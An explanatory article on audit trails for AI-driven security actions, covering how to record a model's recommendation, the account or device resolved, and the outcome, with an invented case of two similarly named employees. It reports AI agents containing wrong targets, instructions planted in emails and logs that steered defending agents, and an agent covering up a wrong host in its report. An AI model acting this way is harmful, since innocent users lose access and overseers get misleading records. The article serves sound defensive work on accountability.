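# Audit trails for automated security actions: recording the recommendation, the resolved identity and the outcome

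## Automated security actions and their logs

An automated security action is a change that software makes to an account, device, file or network rule in response to a suspected threat. For example, the software might disable an employee's account after a suspicious sign-in or disconnect an infected laptop from the network. The action's audit trail is the set of records that lets someone later establish who or what requested the change, which account or device it affected, and what state that account or device ended up in. AI models now do part of this work, which makes the trail harder to keep because a model can name its target loosely, in ordinary language, while the software that makes the change needs one exact account.

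### From alert to response

Many large organisations run a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches computers and accounts for signs of attack. The team works from logs, the records that machines and applications keep of their activity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a government guide, defines the two main kinds of software these teams use. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects logs from across the network, compares them with a baseline of normal activity and raises an alert when something looks unusual. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform responds by running playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps that start when a particular trigger occurs.

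Before responding to an alert, an analyst pulls logs from several tools and checks addresses and files against lists of known threats to decide whether the alert is real. Gathering this material can take most of an hour before the analyst starts to assess it, according to Sasha Slankamenac, an AI practice lead at Dariel, in IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026). If the alert is real, the analyst responds by hand or starts a playbook. A playbook for a stolen password might look up the account, disable it, end its open sessions and file a ticket.

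Automated security actions do not require AI. Firewalls have long blocked traffic on their own, and playbooks have run for years. The risk of acting on a false alarm is not new either. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake a user's regular behaviour for an incident and act against it. According to Slankamenac, generative AI adds the ability to read context, combine evidence from different sources and choose between possible actions.

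### Where AI models sit in the chain

Some models only make recommendations. Elastic, a security software company, runs three AI agents (programs in which a model works through a task in steps, often by calling other software) in its own security operations center. One agent looks for patterns in the past 30 days of cases, another queries the logs and reaches a verdict, and the last writes a summary for the analyst, who closes the case. The agents' verdicts matched the analysts' closing reasons about 60% of the time at first, and 92% after Elastic gave the agents more context, such as written instructions for each type of alert. This match rate measures how well the agents judge alerts, not how often they name the right account. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent also stops at a verdict with reasons, for phishing, identity and cloud alerts, according to *Security Copilot in Defender*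 (cristinadagamah, 2026).

Other products also take action. Splunk, a maker of SIEM and SOAR software, announced a Guided Response Agent in 2026 that executes steps such as quarantining a device. Marti (2026) writes in *The Evolution of the SOC* that the agent follows the customer's own written procedures. Mitra writes in *From AI Assistance to Agentic Action* that people still approve high-impact actions in a later release of the same product.

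The security company Blackpoint Cyber lets its software do more without human approval. *The Clock Is Ticking*, its July 2026 announcement, introduces an agent for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. Once the agent's confidence passes a threshold, it suspends the account, forces a password reset, disrupts active sessions and logs its reasoning. Less certain cases go to a human analyst. According to the company's own figures, its product contains an attack in under two minutes on average, and its fastest time is 21 seconds.

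Much automatic response still runs on fixed rules. Microsoft's *The agentic SOC* describes one layer of rule-based controls that automatically block known attack patterns and another layer of agents that investigate and coordinate. Microsoft expects the agents to move "from assistance to action" as customers come to trust them, and to take on tasks such as containing compromised identities (accounts that an attacker controls).

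Automated security actions can finish before anyone has time to review them. In a case Microsoft published in 2026, Microsoft Defender detected malicious code on a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, at 09:23:20. The software selected device isolation at 09:25:02, started the playbook 14 seconds later and finished 12 seconds after that, 128 seconds after the first detection. Nobody in QNET's SOC acted during that time. Slankamenac argues that requiring a person to approve every step would bring back the delay that automation was meant to remove. If he is right, people will check many of these actions only afterwards, with only the records to check them against. In PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos recommends that kind of checking, especially in the first 90 to 180 days of a deployment. Sophos already closes more than half of its managed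 cases through autonomous functions.

### What the common actions do to the wrong person

A few actions make up much of the automated response. The descriptions of their effects below come from Microsoft's documentation for Defender for Identity, its account-protection product, and a help page from the cloud reseller Sherweb.

| Action | What it does | What it costs someone wrongly hit |
|---|---|---|
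| Disable account | Prevents sign-in and access to network resources; leaves documents, calendar and email in place | All work that needs a sign-in, until an administrator re-enables the account |
| Revoke sessions | Ends sign-ins that are already open | A forced new sign-in, which nobody can undo after the fact |
| Force password change | Makes the user choose a new password at the next sign-in | An interruption, and perhaps a call to the help desk |
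| Isolate device | Cuts the computer's network connections, apart from those that security services need | Email, shared files and online tools on that machine, until release |
| Block domain | Stops the organisation's computers from reaching an internet address | Access to that site, for everyone who needs it |

In April 2025, administrators at various organisations reported mass lockouts from Microsoft Entra ID, the company's cloud directory of user accounts. According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, the cause appears to have been false alerts about leaked passwords, which Microsoft had generated by mistake. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), one administrator describes being locked out on a Saturday morning. The audit log recorded the action as "Update StsRefreshTokenValidFrom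 Timestamp", which is clear only to readers who know that moving this timestamp forces a user to sign in again.

The April lockouts were false positives. The software locked the intended accounts, but the suspicion behind the action was mistaken. In a wrong-target action, the suspicion is correct and the action runs as designed, but it affects the wrong account or device, so an innocent person loses access while the attacker keeps it. Published accuracy figures mostly concern false positives. Microsoft holds automatic device isolation to 99% precision, meaning that about one isolation in a hundred may hit a device that was never compromised. Slankamenac suggests in IT-Online that a business might accept one or two percent of actions as false positives for someone to reverse by hand. Neither figure includes cases in which the software correctly identified a threat but acted on the wrong device.

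Acting on the wrong target is also becoming more harmful. Microsoft (2026) announced that from October one Defender workflow could apply an action to all of a person's supported accounts, including those in outside services such as Okta, Google Workspace and Salesforce. Misidentifying the person can therefore affect all of those accounts. Microsoft advises customers to train analysts to verify the selected accounts before they confirm, but this does not help with actions that Defender's automatic attack disruption starts without an analyst.

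### Who acted, and on whom

Every automated security action involves at least two identities. The acting identity is the person, agent or service account (an account that belongs to a piece of software) under whose authority the action runs. The resolved identity is the specific account or device that the system determined to be the target, given by its permanent identifier.

The acting identity alone can be hard to pin down. Suppose an analyst clicks "disable" in Microsoft's Defender portal. The portal first checks that the analyst's role permits the action, and then, as Microsoft documents, the system that manages the target account carries it out:

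- For an account in Active Directory, the directory that many companies run on their own servers, a Defender component makes the change under the server's local system account.
- For an account in Entra ID, an application that Microsoft manages makes the change. Its name is "Microsoft Defender for Identity", though in older installations it may appear as "Radius Aad Syncer".
- For an account with another provider, such as Okta, Defender uses whatever credentials the customer configured for the connection.

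A reviewer who opens the directory's log may therefore find a machine account or an unfamiliar application where they expected the analyst's name. An AI agent adds more steps between the analyst and the action. Baez's *MCP and the Agentic SOC* traces these steps from the human to the agent, through the client and server software that connect the agent to outside tools, to the tool and finally to the business action.

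Security teams have worked hard on recording who acted, because audit logs traditionally exist to hold someone to account. Baez wants authentication records to identify the initiating user, the agent, the service account, the client software, the sign-in method, the permissions, the source and the outcome. His list omits the account the agent acted on, although that might appear in the separate record of tool calls he also proposes. Security Boulevard's *AI-Powered Security Operations* has a similar gap. It recommends recording who or what made the decision, which signals triggered it and whether a human could have overridden it, but a log could record all of this correctly for an action taken against the wrong person.

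Many audit logs have a target field that records the account the command reached. A reviewer cannot tell from this field whether the alert was about the same account.

### The Morgan example

In an invented example, a company employs Stephen Morgan and Steven Morgan. An attacker has taken over Stephen's account. Steven has done nothing wrong. Each account in the company's directory has an object ID, a permanent string unique to that account. Stephen's ends in 7c41 and Steven's ends in 9e02.

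1. The SIEM raises an alert about Stephen Morgan's account, 7c41.
2. An AI model reads the alert and the surrounding logs. It concludes, correctly, that an attacker controls the account, and it recommends disabling "S. Morgan".
3. A playbook takes that name and looks it up in the directory. The lookup returns Steven Morgan, 9e02.
4. The playbook sends the directory a command to disable 9e02.
5. The directory carries out the command and reports success, and the playbook writes one line to its log:

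`disable user: success`

Steven Morgan can no longer sign in, but the attacker can still sign in as Stephen. No component has crashed or returned an error, and an analyst who glances at the log could reasonably think the threat is over.

The line is accurate as far as it goes. A reviewer who has nothing else, though, cannot answer any of these questions:

- Which account did the playbook disable, 7c41 or 9e02?
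- Which account did the alert concern?
- What did the model recommend, and in what words did it name the target?
- How did the playbook get from "S. Morgan" to a single account, and did the directory hold more than one match?
- Under whose authority did the command run, and did a person approve it?
- Does "success" mean that the directory accepted the request, or that someone checked the account afterwards and found it disabled?
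- Is the account still disabled? Sherweb warns that where a company synchronises Entra ID with another directory, the synchronisation may undo a disabling after a few minutes.
- Can the attacker still use Stephen Morgan's account?

Adding the target's object ID to the log line would settle the first question, but a reviewer would notice the mistake only if they also had the ID from the alert and thought to compare the two.

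### Hogkinson's "AI identity corruption"

James Hogkinson describes a closely related failure in *When AI Acts on the Wrong Identity*, an article on Splunk's website. Hogkinson is a security researcher at Cisco, which owns Splunk. He uses the term "AI identity corruption" for cases when a model replaces one valid identifier with another. An identifier is any string that a system uses to pick out one account, device or file. His example is the names Steven and Stephen, which might refer to one man in conversation but to two accounts in a directory.

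He contrasts this failure with hallucination, in which a model produces something that does not exist. Looking up an invented username usually returns an error, but a substituted username belongs to a real account, so every later step accepts it. In one of his scenarios, a playbook isolates a clean computer while the infected one stays on the network, and the dashboards and logs show a completed response. The fault is also hard to reproduce, since a model may copy an identifier correctly on one run and change it on the next.

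Hogkinson proposes that the model may recommend an action, but software with fixed rules should check that the user, device or file is the intended one, and the workflow should stop if the identity is ambiguous. He argues that this lets a security team trace the model's recommendation, the identity the system resolved and the action that followed. He adds that a head of security needs more than a record that a workflow succeeded.

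The article argues entirely from examples. It reports no incidents, experiments or error rates, so a reader cannot tell from it how often models swap identifiers. Hogkinson also presents SOAR platforms as the established way to separate recommendation from execution. Splunk sells one, but the case for keeping the trace does not depend on buying it.

His term does not quite fit the Morgan case either, because the model there shortens a name rather than swapping one valid identifier for another. The shortened name fits two people, and the directory lookup picks the wrong one. A strict playbook of the kind Hogkinson recommends would stop on finding two matches for "S. Morgan". A laxer one might confirm only that the chosen account exists, which Steven Morgan's does. To catch the error at that point, the playbook would have to compare 9e02 with the 7c41 in the original alert, which it can do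 only if the alert's object ID is passed along with the recommendation.

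## Recording what the model recommended

The log line in the Morgan example does not include the words "S. Morgan", so a reviewer can recover them only if some component stored the model's output before the playbook acted on it.

### What to capture before anything runs

The record starts with the proposed action and target, exactly as the model wrote them. If the model wrote "S. Morgan", the record should hold "S. Morgan", even if the playbook immediately converts it to an object ID. The record should also include the alert, with its reference number and every identifier it carried, so that a reviewer can compare the target against them.

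A model usually receives only a small part of the logs, so the record also needs to include the evidence that the software retrieved for it. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which fixed queries condense the logs into summaries, and a search step passes the model the seven summaries closest to the question. In one of the paper's 17 malware cases, Claude Sonnet 4 found 50% of the reference answers when given three summaries and 100% when given seven. In another case, a query that returned only the top ten entries omitted an eleventh address, which the attacker was using to control infected machines. Without the retrieved material, a reviewer cannot tell whether the model overlooked the right account or never received it.

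Model and prompt versions matter for a similar reason. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, want a deployment record to include the model version, the prompt template, the retrieval and tool configuration, and the decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks words. Their example is a bank trying to find out which version of its mortgage chatbot gave a customer bad advice. Even a few words in a prompt can change which account a model names. When Cadet and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the user of an infected computer, it gave the computer's own account, `desktop-e7fhjs4$`, instead of the user, `damon.bauer`. The model stopped confusing the two after they added a short note ruling out machine accounts, a change that would not show up in a log that recorded only "GPT-4".

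The tool description, which tells the model what a tool does and what to put in each argument, is easy to leave out of the record. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the intended action of a tool call as whatever the call means under that description. On this view, nobody can interpret a stored call without the description that went with it. If the description of the disabling tool specified an object ID, a model that wrote "S. Morgan" filled in the argument wrongly. If it specified only a "user", the model did what the description allowed, and the description needs fixing.

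The record needs to show when the alert arrived, when each query ran and when the model finished its output, because directories and attacks can change between those moments. In the QNET case the whole response took 128 seconds, so times rounded to the minute would make most of its steps look simultaneous.

Where the software captures the call also matters, because the harness, the program that runs the agent and passes its calls to tools, can change a call on the way. Yang and colleagues studied 47,828 shell calls (commands typed to an operating system) from real working sessions. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. When failures were judged from the agents' transcripts alone, 95.1% were attributed to the model, although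 the software between the model and the tool had caused more than half.

Those figures don't measure how often security actions are changed. When the researchers replayed the Bash calls, none outside the risky group changed, and a call that disables one named user is short and plain. But Windows account names often contain a backslash, as in `CORP\smorgan`, which many programs write as two. Storing the call both as the model emitted it and as the tool received it would show whether the model or the software between them made a given change.

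### Why a later summary cannot replace the output

Some products attach a written summary to each case, as Elastic's third agent does. This summary is a second piece of model output, and the model can alter details while writing it. The closest measurement of this problem is in Hoang's *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. Hoang gave a travel-booking agent a list of flights from a real search and had it present the list to the user. Hoang ran 50 queries under four conditions and compared every value with the original data.

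In the three conditions where the model rewrote the list, it corrupted 11 to 13% of the values without signalling an error. The errors included wrong times, missing rows and abbreviated names. Forcing the output into a fixed schema made no difference on average, because a schema constrains the form of a value and a wrong time has the same form as a right one. In the fourth condition, software sent the search results directly to the user alongside the model's text, and every value arrived intact.

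The result shows that a model can garble clean data it has just received. The 11% rate doesn't predict how often a recommendation to disable one account would name the wrong person, because a flight list contains far more values than such a recommendation. If a summary of the Morgan case read "disabled Steven Morgan's account as recommended", a reviewer without the original output could not tell that the model never wrote "Steven".

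Written accounts can also disagree with the structured fields beside them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes staged security incidents in which agents for different parties had to work together and one agent had private instructions to cover something up. In one run, the lead agent isolated the gateway vpn-gw-1. A second agent found that the compromised machine was vpn-gw-2 and objected, but the lead refused to change the target. The second agent's final report identified vpn-gw-2 in its prose but gave vpn-gw-1 in the `contained_host` field.

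The researchers count this as a failure because the wrong host ended up in the record even though the agent had detected the error. The field was also badly designed, since it had to hold both the host that needed containing and the host that the lead had contained. Separate fields for the recommended target and the command's target could have held both.

Privacy is the usual objection to storing full outputs, since they may quote emails or name employees. The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues stores a hash of each response, a short fingerprint computed from its text, with an optional preview. A hash can prove that a stored copy matches the original, but without a copy, nobody can recover the words "S. Morgan" from it. Their broader design links the audit trail to fuller logs with tighter access, and a security team would need those logs.

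### What a stated reason can prove

Most security agents give a reason with each recommendation, and the record should include it as evidence of what the model wrote. But the same process generated both, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reason describes what led to the recommendation. For example, a model might cite the alert when the name it chose came from an email further down in the evidence. Ojewale and colleagues similarly point out that audit trails in general establish the order of events without showing that one event caused another.

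References to evidence are more useful than a free-form explanation because software can check them. Cadet and colleagues had their models end each answer with a list of the files that supported it, and the output separately listed the files the system had retrieved. In one example, the model cited four of the seven items it received. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, requires the model to return the ID of each event it relied on. A program can then confirm that those events exist and concern the proposed target. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) also proposes that agents support their choice of targets with specific log records.

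A citation is still the model's own report of what it used. To learn what affected the choice, an investigator would have to rerun the model with one item removed and see whether the target changed. That requires the original evidence, prompt, tool definitions and model version, so the record needs all of these in addition to the model's stated reason. It may also require many runs, because the output can vary between runs under most decoding settings.

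### When the model chooses the wrong target

A model can write an identifier perfectly and still pick the wrong account or device. *OpenSec* (Barnes, January 2026) tests this most directly, using a simulated attack on a company network. The attacker, itself a language model confined to a fixed set of moves, sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to other machines, reaches the data and tries to send it out of the network. The defending model can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a computer, block a domain or reset a user. It has 15 steps, and the attack continues while it investigates.

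OpenSec scores only the containment actions that a model executes, comparing them with the known facts of the scenario, whereas earlier benchmarks often graded the model's written answer. Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the fourth column is the third divided by the second.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with at least one wrong containment | Wrong containment, as a share of episodes where the model acted | Containments preceded by trusted evidence on the target |
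|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 (82.5%) | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 (65%) | 70% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 (57.5%) | 77% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 (45%) | 72% | 39.2% |

According to Barnes, every model correctly identified the real attack when it acted, but then acted against unrelated targets as well. Each model averaged a little over four wrong containments for every ten correct ones. Barnes describes this as a lack of restraint, and considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly calibrated because it waited until about step 11 and acted in fewer episodes. But once Sonnet did act, it made a wrong containment about as often as DeepSeek (fourth column). Much of its advantage came from the 15 episodes in which it contained nothing, and OpenSec's scoring does not penalise a missed attack.

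The final column matters most for record-keeping. Barnes checked whether the model had fetched trusted evidence about a target before acting against it, and for most containments it had not. A security team could calculate the same figure for its own agents if the log stores each retrieval in order, with the account or device it concerned. The calculation requires no ground truth about the attack, so the figure is one of the few warning signs available on the day of the attack.

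Barnes also planted instructions in the emails and logs to steer the defender. Crude instructions rarely worked, but those that fitted the situation succeeded in 15 to 25% of cases, depending on the model. An instruction counted as successful if the model used a string, such as a hostname, that appeared only in the planted text. An investigator can run the same test after a real incident, but only with both the retrieved evidence and the original call.

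Several limitations make the OpenSec rates unreliable as predictions. With 40 episodes, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The paper lists 20 standard scenarios in its evaluation set but elsewhere reports using 40, so some episodes may repeat a scenario. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to try them. No human analysts took the same test. The paper also does not distinguish models that suspected the wrong machine from models that confused two names, so the Morgan error could account for all, some or none of the wrong actions.

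### Tests of newer models

Several later studies cover newer models than these four, but none repeats OpenSec's measurement. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models the disk contents of ten compromised servers and asked for a report and a repair plan. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%. Models tended to propose the obvious first fix and leave out the rest, which is a different fault from acting too widely. Other models graded the plans and nobody carried them out, so the study provides no count of wrong-target actions. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), the agent correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms, within the 70 to 80% range for human analysts, but the benchmark tests how well the agent judges alerts and ends before anyone acts.

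In Canale's November 2026 simulation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 erred in the opposite direction from the models in OpenSec. Asked to decide which alerts were harmless, they removed 90% of the false alarms they saw but also dismissed 31 to 44% of the real attacks. When fixed rules decided in advance which alerts the model could close, Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in the main test, but it dismissed four in a later test on fresh data. In both studies, the models overused an action available to them, which was containment in OpenSec and closing alerts in Canale's simulation. A team cannot assume that either error rate will carry over to its own prompt and tools, which is one more reason to record both.

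### When the model changes the identifier

A model may also choose the right account but write it down incorrectly. Hogkinson's article gave no rate for this error. The copying studies published in 2026 test a more basic ability, reproducing a string accurately from the input, and do not measure how often the error occurs in security tools.

In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 11 openly available models lists of long decimal numbers to copy into a program. With 100 numbers, 41% of runs were perfect, and one model, gpt-oss-120b, never made a mistake. None of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers was perfect. Output length probably caused some of those failures, since the best runs all stopped at around 270 numbers.

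Length is part of the explanation for copying errors in general. A model writes text in tokens, pieces that are often a few characters long. If each token has a small chance e of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then the probability of copying T tokens without error is:

(1 − e)^T

Haque and colleagues use this formula to explain why long copies fail. The error rates in the table below are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

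| Chance of error per token | 20 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.0% | 36.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 90.5% | 67.0% |

An object ID might take about 20 tokens, so a model that is bad at copying long documents could still copy nearly every ID correctly. But in an organisation that handles 1,000 recommendations a day, the first rate would give about 20 damaged IDs a day and the second about 2. The formula is only a rough guide, because Haque and colleagues found that accuracy per number fell as the lists grew.

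The formula leaves out errors caused by repetition. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro copied strings of two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 tokens long. All three miscopied a substantial share of the strings, and did so more often as the strings got longer. The researchers then built strings by repeating a short block up to 1,000 tokens and randomly changing some of the symbols. The models copied these strings correctly less often when more of the repeated blocks stayed intact.

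Wen and colleagues explain this by describing two ways to copy. A model can track position, writing the 50th symbol by finding the 50th symbol in the source. Or it can match context, looking in the source for the last few symbols it wrote and writing whatever follows them. Matching context works well in ordinary prose, where a given run of words seldom occurs twice. In a repetitive string, the same run occurs in many places with different symbols after it, and the model may continue from the wrong one. The researchers conjecture that language models mix both methods. In a small model trained to copy, they found that attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier text to draw on, went partly to the correct position and partly to wrong positions nearby.

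Computer names could have the same problem. Suppose the evidence mentions both `FIN-LT-0417` and `FIN-LT-0471`. Once a model has written `FIN-LT-04`, there are two matching places in the evidence to continue from, one followed by 1 and the other by 7. None of these studies tested names like that, although Haque and colleagues suggest near-identical values with long shared beginnings as a future test. Random object IDs should be safer, because two of them rarely share more than a few characters in a row. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) supports this, because leading models that copied random strings accurately failed on repetitive ones. When asked to copy a single character repeated 300 times, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes stopped early and sometimes returned nothing.

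Models can also miscopy ordinary text. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro reproduced passages from contracts exactly only 56% of the time. In the same paper, restricting a model's output so that it copies spans from the source, together with extra training, raised one small model's score from 19% to almost 99%. This kind of restriction would prevent a mangled object ID, but the model could still copy a different person's ID from the source.

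All of these tests use strings that are either far longer than most identifiers or chosen to be difficult. They show that a model may not copy a string exactly, and which strings are risky, but they do not measure the error rate for a single username or hostname.

### Which errors pass without a warning

As with Hogkinson's substituted usernames, a copying error goes unnoticed only if the wrong string belongs to a real account or device. How often that happens depends on the kind of identifier, and it differs greatly between sequential counters and random IDs. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) found both among the identifiers that software tools expose to agents.

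Suppose a company names its computers with four-digit numbers, from 0000 to 9999, and uses 8,000 of the 10,000. If the model replaces the correct number with another at random, 7,999 of the 9,999 possible wrong numbers belong to real machines, so about four in five errors would isolate the wrong computer without an error message. If the company assigned the numbers in order, from 0000 to 7999, an error in a single digit is even more likely to match a real machine. Each machine's number differs by one digit from 36 others, of which 34 are in use, so about 94% of these errors would isolate the wrong computer without an error message.

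A version 4 UUID, a common format for object IDs, contains 122 random bits, which allow about 5 × 10^36 values. In a directory with 100,000 accounts, the chance that a random wrong value belongs to one of them is about 2 in 10^32, so a miscopied UUID will practically always produce a "not found" error.

The protection disappears if the model swaps one whole identifier for another, because every ID in the evidence belongs to something real, however long and random it is. If the logs for the Morgan alert also mention 9e02, perhaps because Steven once shared a file with Stephen, a model that writes 9e02 instead of 7c41 names a valid target. GPT-4 also made a whole-identifier error when it gave Cadet and colleagues the machine account instead of the user's, since both accounts existed.

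An agent may not notice that a tool call ran with a wrong argument. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes an experiment on older models that replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one. In 286 paired runs, this turned a correct result into an incorrect one, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. The agent's own output had been correct in 152 of the 157, so the error would have appeared only in a log of the call as the tool received it, not in a log of what the agent wrote.

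The usual advice is to avoid passing exact values through the model. Haque and colleagues recommend that ordinary software do the copying and checking, and Hoang's fourth condition worked because the data bypassed the model. A playbook could take the object ID directly from the alert and use the model only to choose an action. This works when the alert is about one account, but if the evidence points to an account the alert did not mention, the model still has to name it, and the record has to show where that name came from.

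### The Morgan recommendation as recorded

Here is the record that the company in the example could have stored before the playbook ran. The details are invented.

```
alert:              A-20418, received 10:14:07 UTC
alert subject:      Stephen Morgan, object ID ...7c41
evidence retrieved: sign-in log, mailbox rules, device list
evidence cited:     sign-in log, mailbox rules
model:              triage-model, version 3.2
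prompt:             identity-triage, version 17
settings:           temperature 0.1
tool definition:    disable_user(user: text), version 4
original output:    "Disable S. Morgan. New mail rule after
                     sign-in from unknown device."
proposed action:    disable_user
proposed target:    "S. Morgan"
output completed:   10:14:31 UTC
```

The alert contained an object ID, but the model answered with a name. The tool definition allowed this because it specified the user as free text. A reviewer can see both facts in the record without guessing at the model's reasoning. The record does not include Steven Morgan's object ID, 9e02, because the directory lookup had not run yet.

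## Recording which account or device the system resolved

The stored recommendation names "S. Morgan", but the directory disables an account only when it receives that account's object ID. Resolution is the step that turns a loose reference into one permanent identifier. In the Morgan example it has four parts:

1. The playbook takes the reference "S. Morgan" from the model's output.
2. It searches the directory for accounts that could match and finds two candidates, Stephen Morgan (7c41) and Steven Morgan (9e02).
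3. It compares the candidates, using a fixed rule or other evidence, such as the object ID in the alert.
4. It passes one account's object ID to the next step, or stops because it cannot tell the candidates apart.

A programmer can combine all four parts in one line of code that searches for the name and takes the first result. Steven Morgan then loses his account only because the directory listed him first. If the record holds only the chosen ID, 9e02, a reviewer cannot tell whether there was a second candidate. The record must therefore include the search and the comparison as well as the result.

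### Strong and weak identifiers

How hard it is to resolve an account or device depends on which identifiers the playbook starts with. Microsoft's documentation for Sentinel, its SIEM platform, defines a strong identifier as one that picks out a single account or device without ambiguity. A weak identifier does so only in some circumstances, though several weak ones together can make a strong one. The table gives Microsoft's ratings for common cases, with invented examples.

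| Identifier | Rating | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Account name alone, `stephen.morgan` | Weak | The account's domain |
| User principal name (UPN), a sign-in name in the form of an email address, `stephen.morgan@example.com` | Strong | Nothing |
| Entra object ID | Strong | Nothing |
| Windows security identifier (SID) | Strong for most accounts | The computer's identity, if the account is one built into Windows |
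| Hostname alone, `FIN-LT-0417` | Weak | The computer's domain |
| Private IP address, `10.0.0.5` | Weak | The network it belongs to |
| Public IP address | Strong | Nothing |

"S. Morgan" is a weaker identifier than any in the table because it is a shortened display name, and Sentinel's account schema does not include display names. The rating for public IP addresses means only that the string identifies one address. It does not establish which computer was using that address at the time.

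When an alert gives only a username without its domain, Sentinel does not merge that user with other records of the same account, so one person can appear as two. By contrast, Google's security platform merges records that match on any one of several keys, such as a hostname or an email address, according to Google Cloud's *Using the Entity Context Graph (ECG)*. Splitting one person into two hides part of the history from an analyst, but merging two devices into one is more dangerous for an automated action because a playbook may then find the wrong device's ID filed under the right device's name.

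Sentinel also drops an account from an alert if the alert identifies it only by a common built-in name, such as ADMINISTRATOR or ROOT. A playbook that reads the alert then has no account to act on.

A change in the platform can weaken an identifier without anyone editing the playbook. Since July 2026, Sentinel's account-name field has held only the part of the UPN before the @ sign. Before then, it sometimes held the whole UPN. A playbook that searches on this field may therefore have gone from using a strong identifier to a weak one. Microsoft advises customers to rebuild the full UPN from the name and the domain. If the record keeps the exact string the playbook searched for, a reviewer can see when the searches changed.

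### Identifiers that change hands

A strong identifier singles out one account, but not necessarily the same one a year later. Sentinel rates the UPN as strong, yet Microsoft's *Secure applications and APIs by validating claims* advises developers not to base access decisions on it, because it often changes over an account's lifetime. It also advises against using email addresses, because they are not unique.

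*The False Identifier Anti-pattern* (Dingle, 2023) explains both problems. Two accounts can share an address at the same time, as when a person has a guest account for joint projects with a company and a customer account with its shop. An address can also pass from one person to another. In Dingle's example, Frida Smith joins a company after Fred Smith leaves and receives his old address, fsmith@company.com. Dingle, who works on identity standards at Microsoft, wants an account identifier to be unique within the system that issues it, never reassigned, and stable over time.

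Ananda Babu and Kandaswamy, in *Use user IDs in IAM policies for access control and automation*, describe the same problem with usernames at Amazon Web Services. John Doe leaves, an administrator deletes his account `j.doe`, and Jane Doe later gets an account with the same name. Any access rule that mentions `j.doe` now gives John's permissions to Jane. They recommend using the user ID that Amazon assigns to each account, which never changes. They are concerned about the wrong person gaining access, but a reused username can also cause a playbook to remove the wrong person's access. If the playbook acts on an old alert about `j.doe`, it disables Jane's account for something that happened on John's.

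Some organisations limit how soon an identifier can be reused. Truyo's *IA.L2-3.5.5* (2021), a copy of US assessment guidance, gives the example of an employee called Riley who leaves and is replaced by another Riley. Policy forbids reusing an identifier for 24 months, so the new employee gets the account name `riley02` and a laptop named `riley02-laptop01`. But a search for "Riley" may still return both people while the old account exists, and the account names differ by only two characters.

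Groups and software have the same problem as people. *Security requirement*, in the documentation for the access-rule language Cedar, warns that a new group may inherit the permissions of a deleted one with the same name. It requires identifiers that are "unique, normalized, immutable, and non-recyclable". Even an identifier designed for this purpose may not meet these requirements. Dingle advises applications to identify an account by the "subject" in its sign-in token, together with the system that issued the token. But *Mutable subjects in federated identity credentials* (2026), which describes a page Microsoft added to its documentation in July, covers subjects that can change and later be taken over by a different party. A team should check how each system issues its IDs before treating them as permanent.

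### Looking up the right moment

IP addresses are reassigned most often. On most office networks, a server assigns each device an address for a limited time, using a protocol called DHCP, and later assigns the same address to another device. *Adoption Guide* (Martin, 2026), which covers Google's security platform, gives the example of an analyst who investigates a malware alert from 192.168.1.50 three days after the event. By then the address belongs to a printer in the lobby, but at the time of the alert it belonged to a laptop named Jane-Finance-Laptop. A playbook that looked up the current holder would isolate the printer and leave the laptop on the network.

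Google's software avoids this by checking the DHCP server's lease records, going back up to five days before the period under investigation, to find which device held the address at the time of the event. If the records have gaps, the software assumes that the last known holder kept the address, up to a time limit. Domain controllers and core routers often have manually assigned addresses, which leave no lease records, so this method cannot identify them. If two offices use the same private addresses and the company doesn't label each office's logs, the software can treat a laptop in one office and a printer in the other as the same device.

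A hostname does not always identify a single device. Thousands of phones may report the name "iPhone", and Google's software may stop using such a name to link records.

Microsoft's *Find devices by internal IP API* describes an equivalent search. The caller supplies an address and a time within the past 30 days, and the software returns every device seen with that address within 15 minutes before or after that time. If two laptops used the address ten minutes apart, both may appear, and a person or another program has to choose between them.

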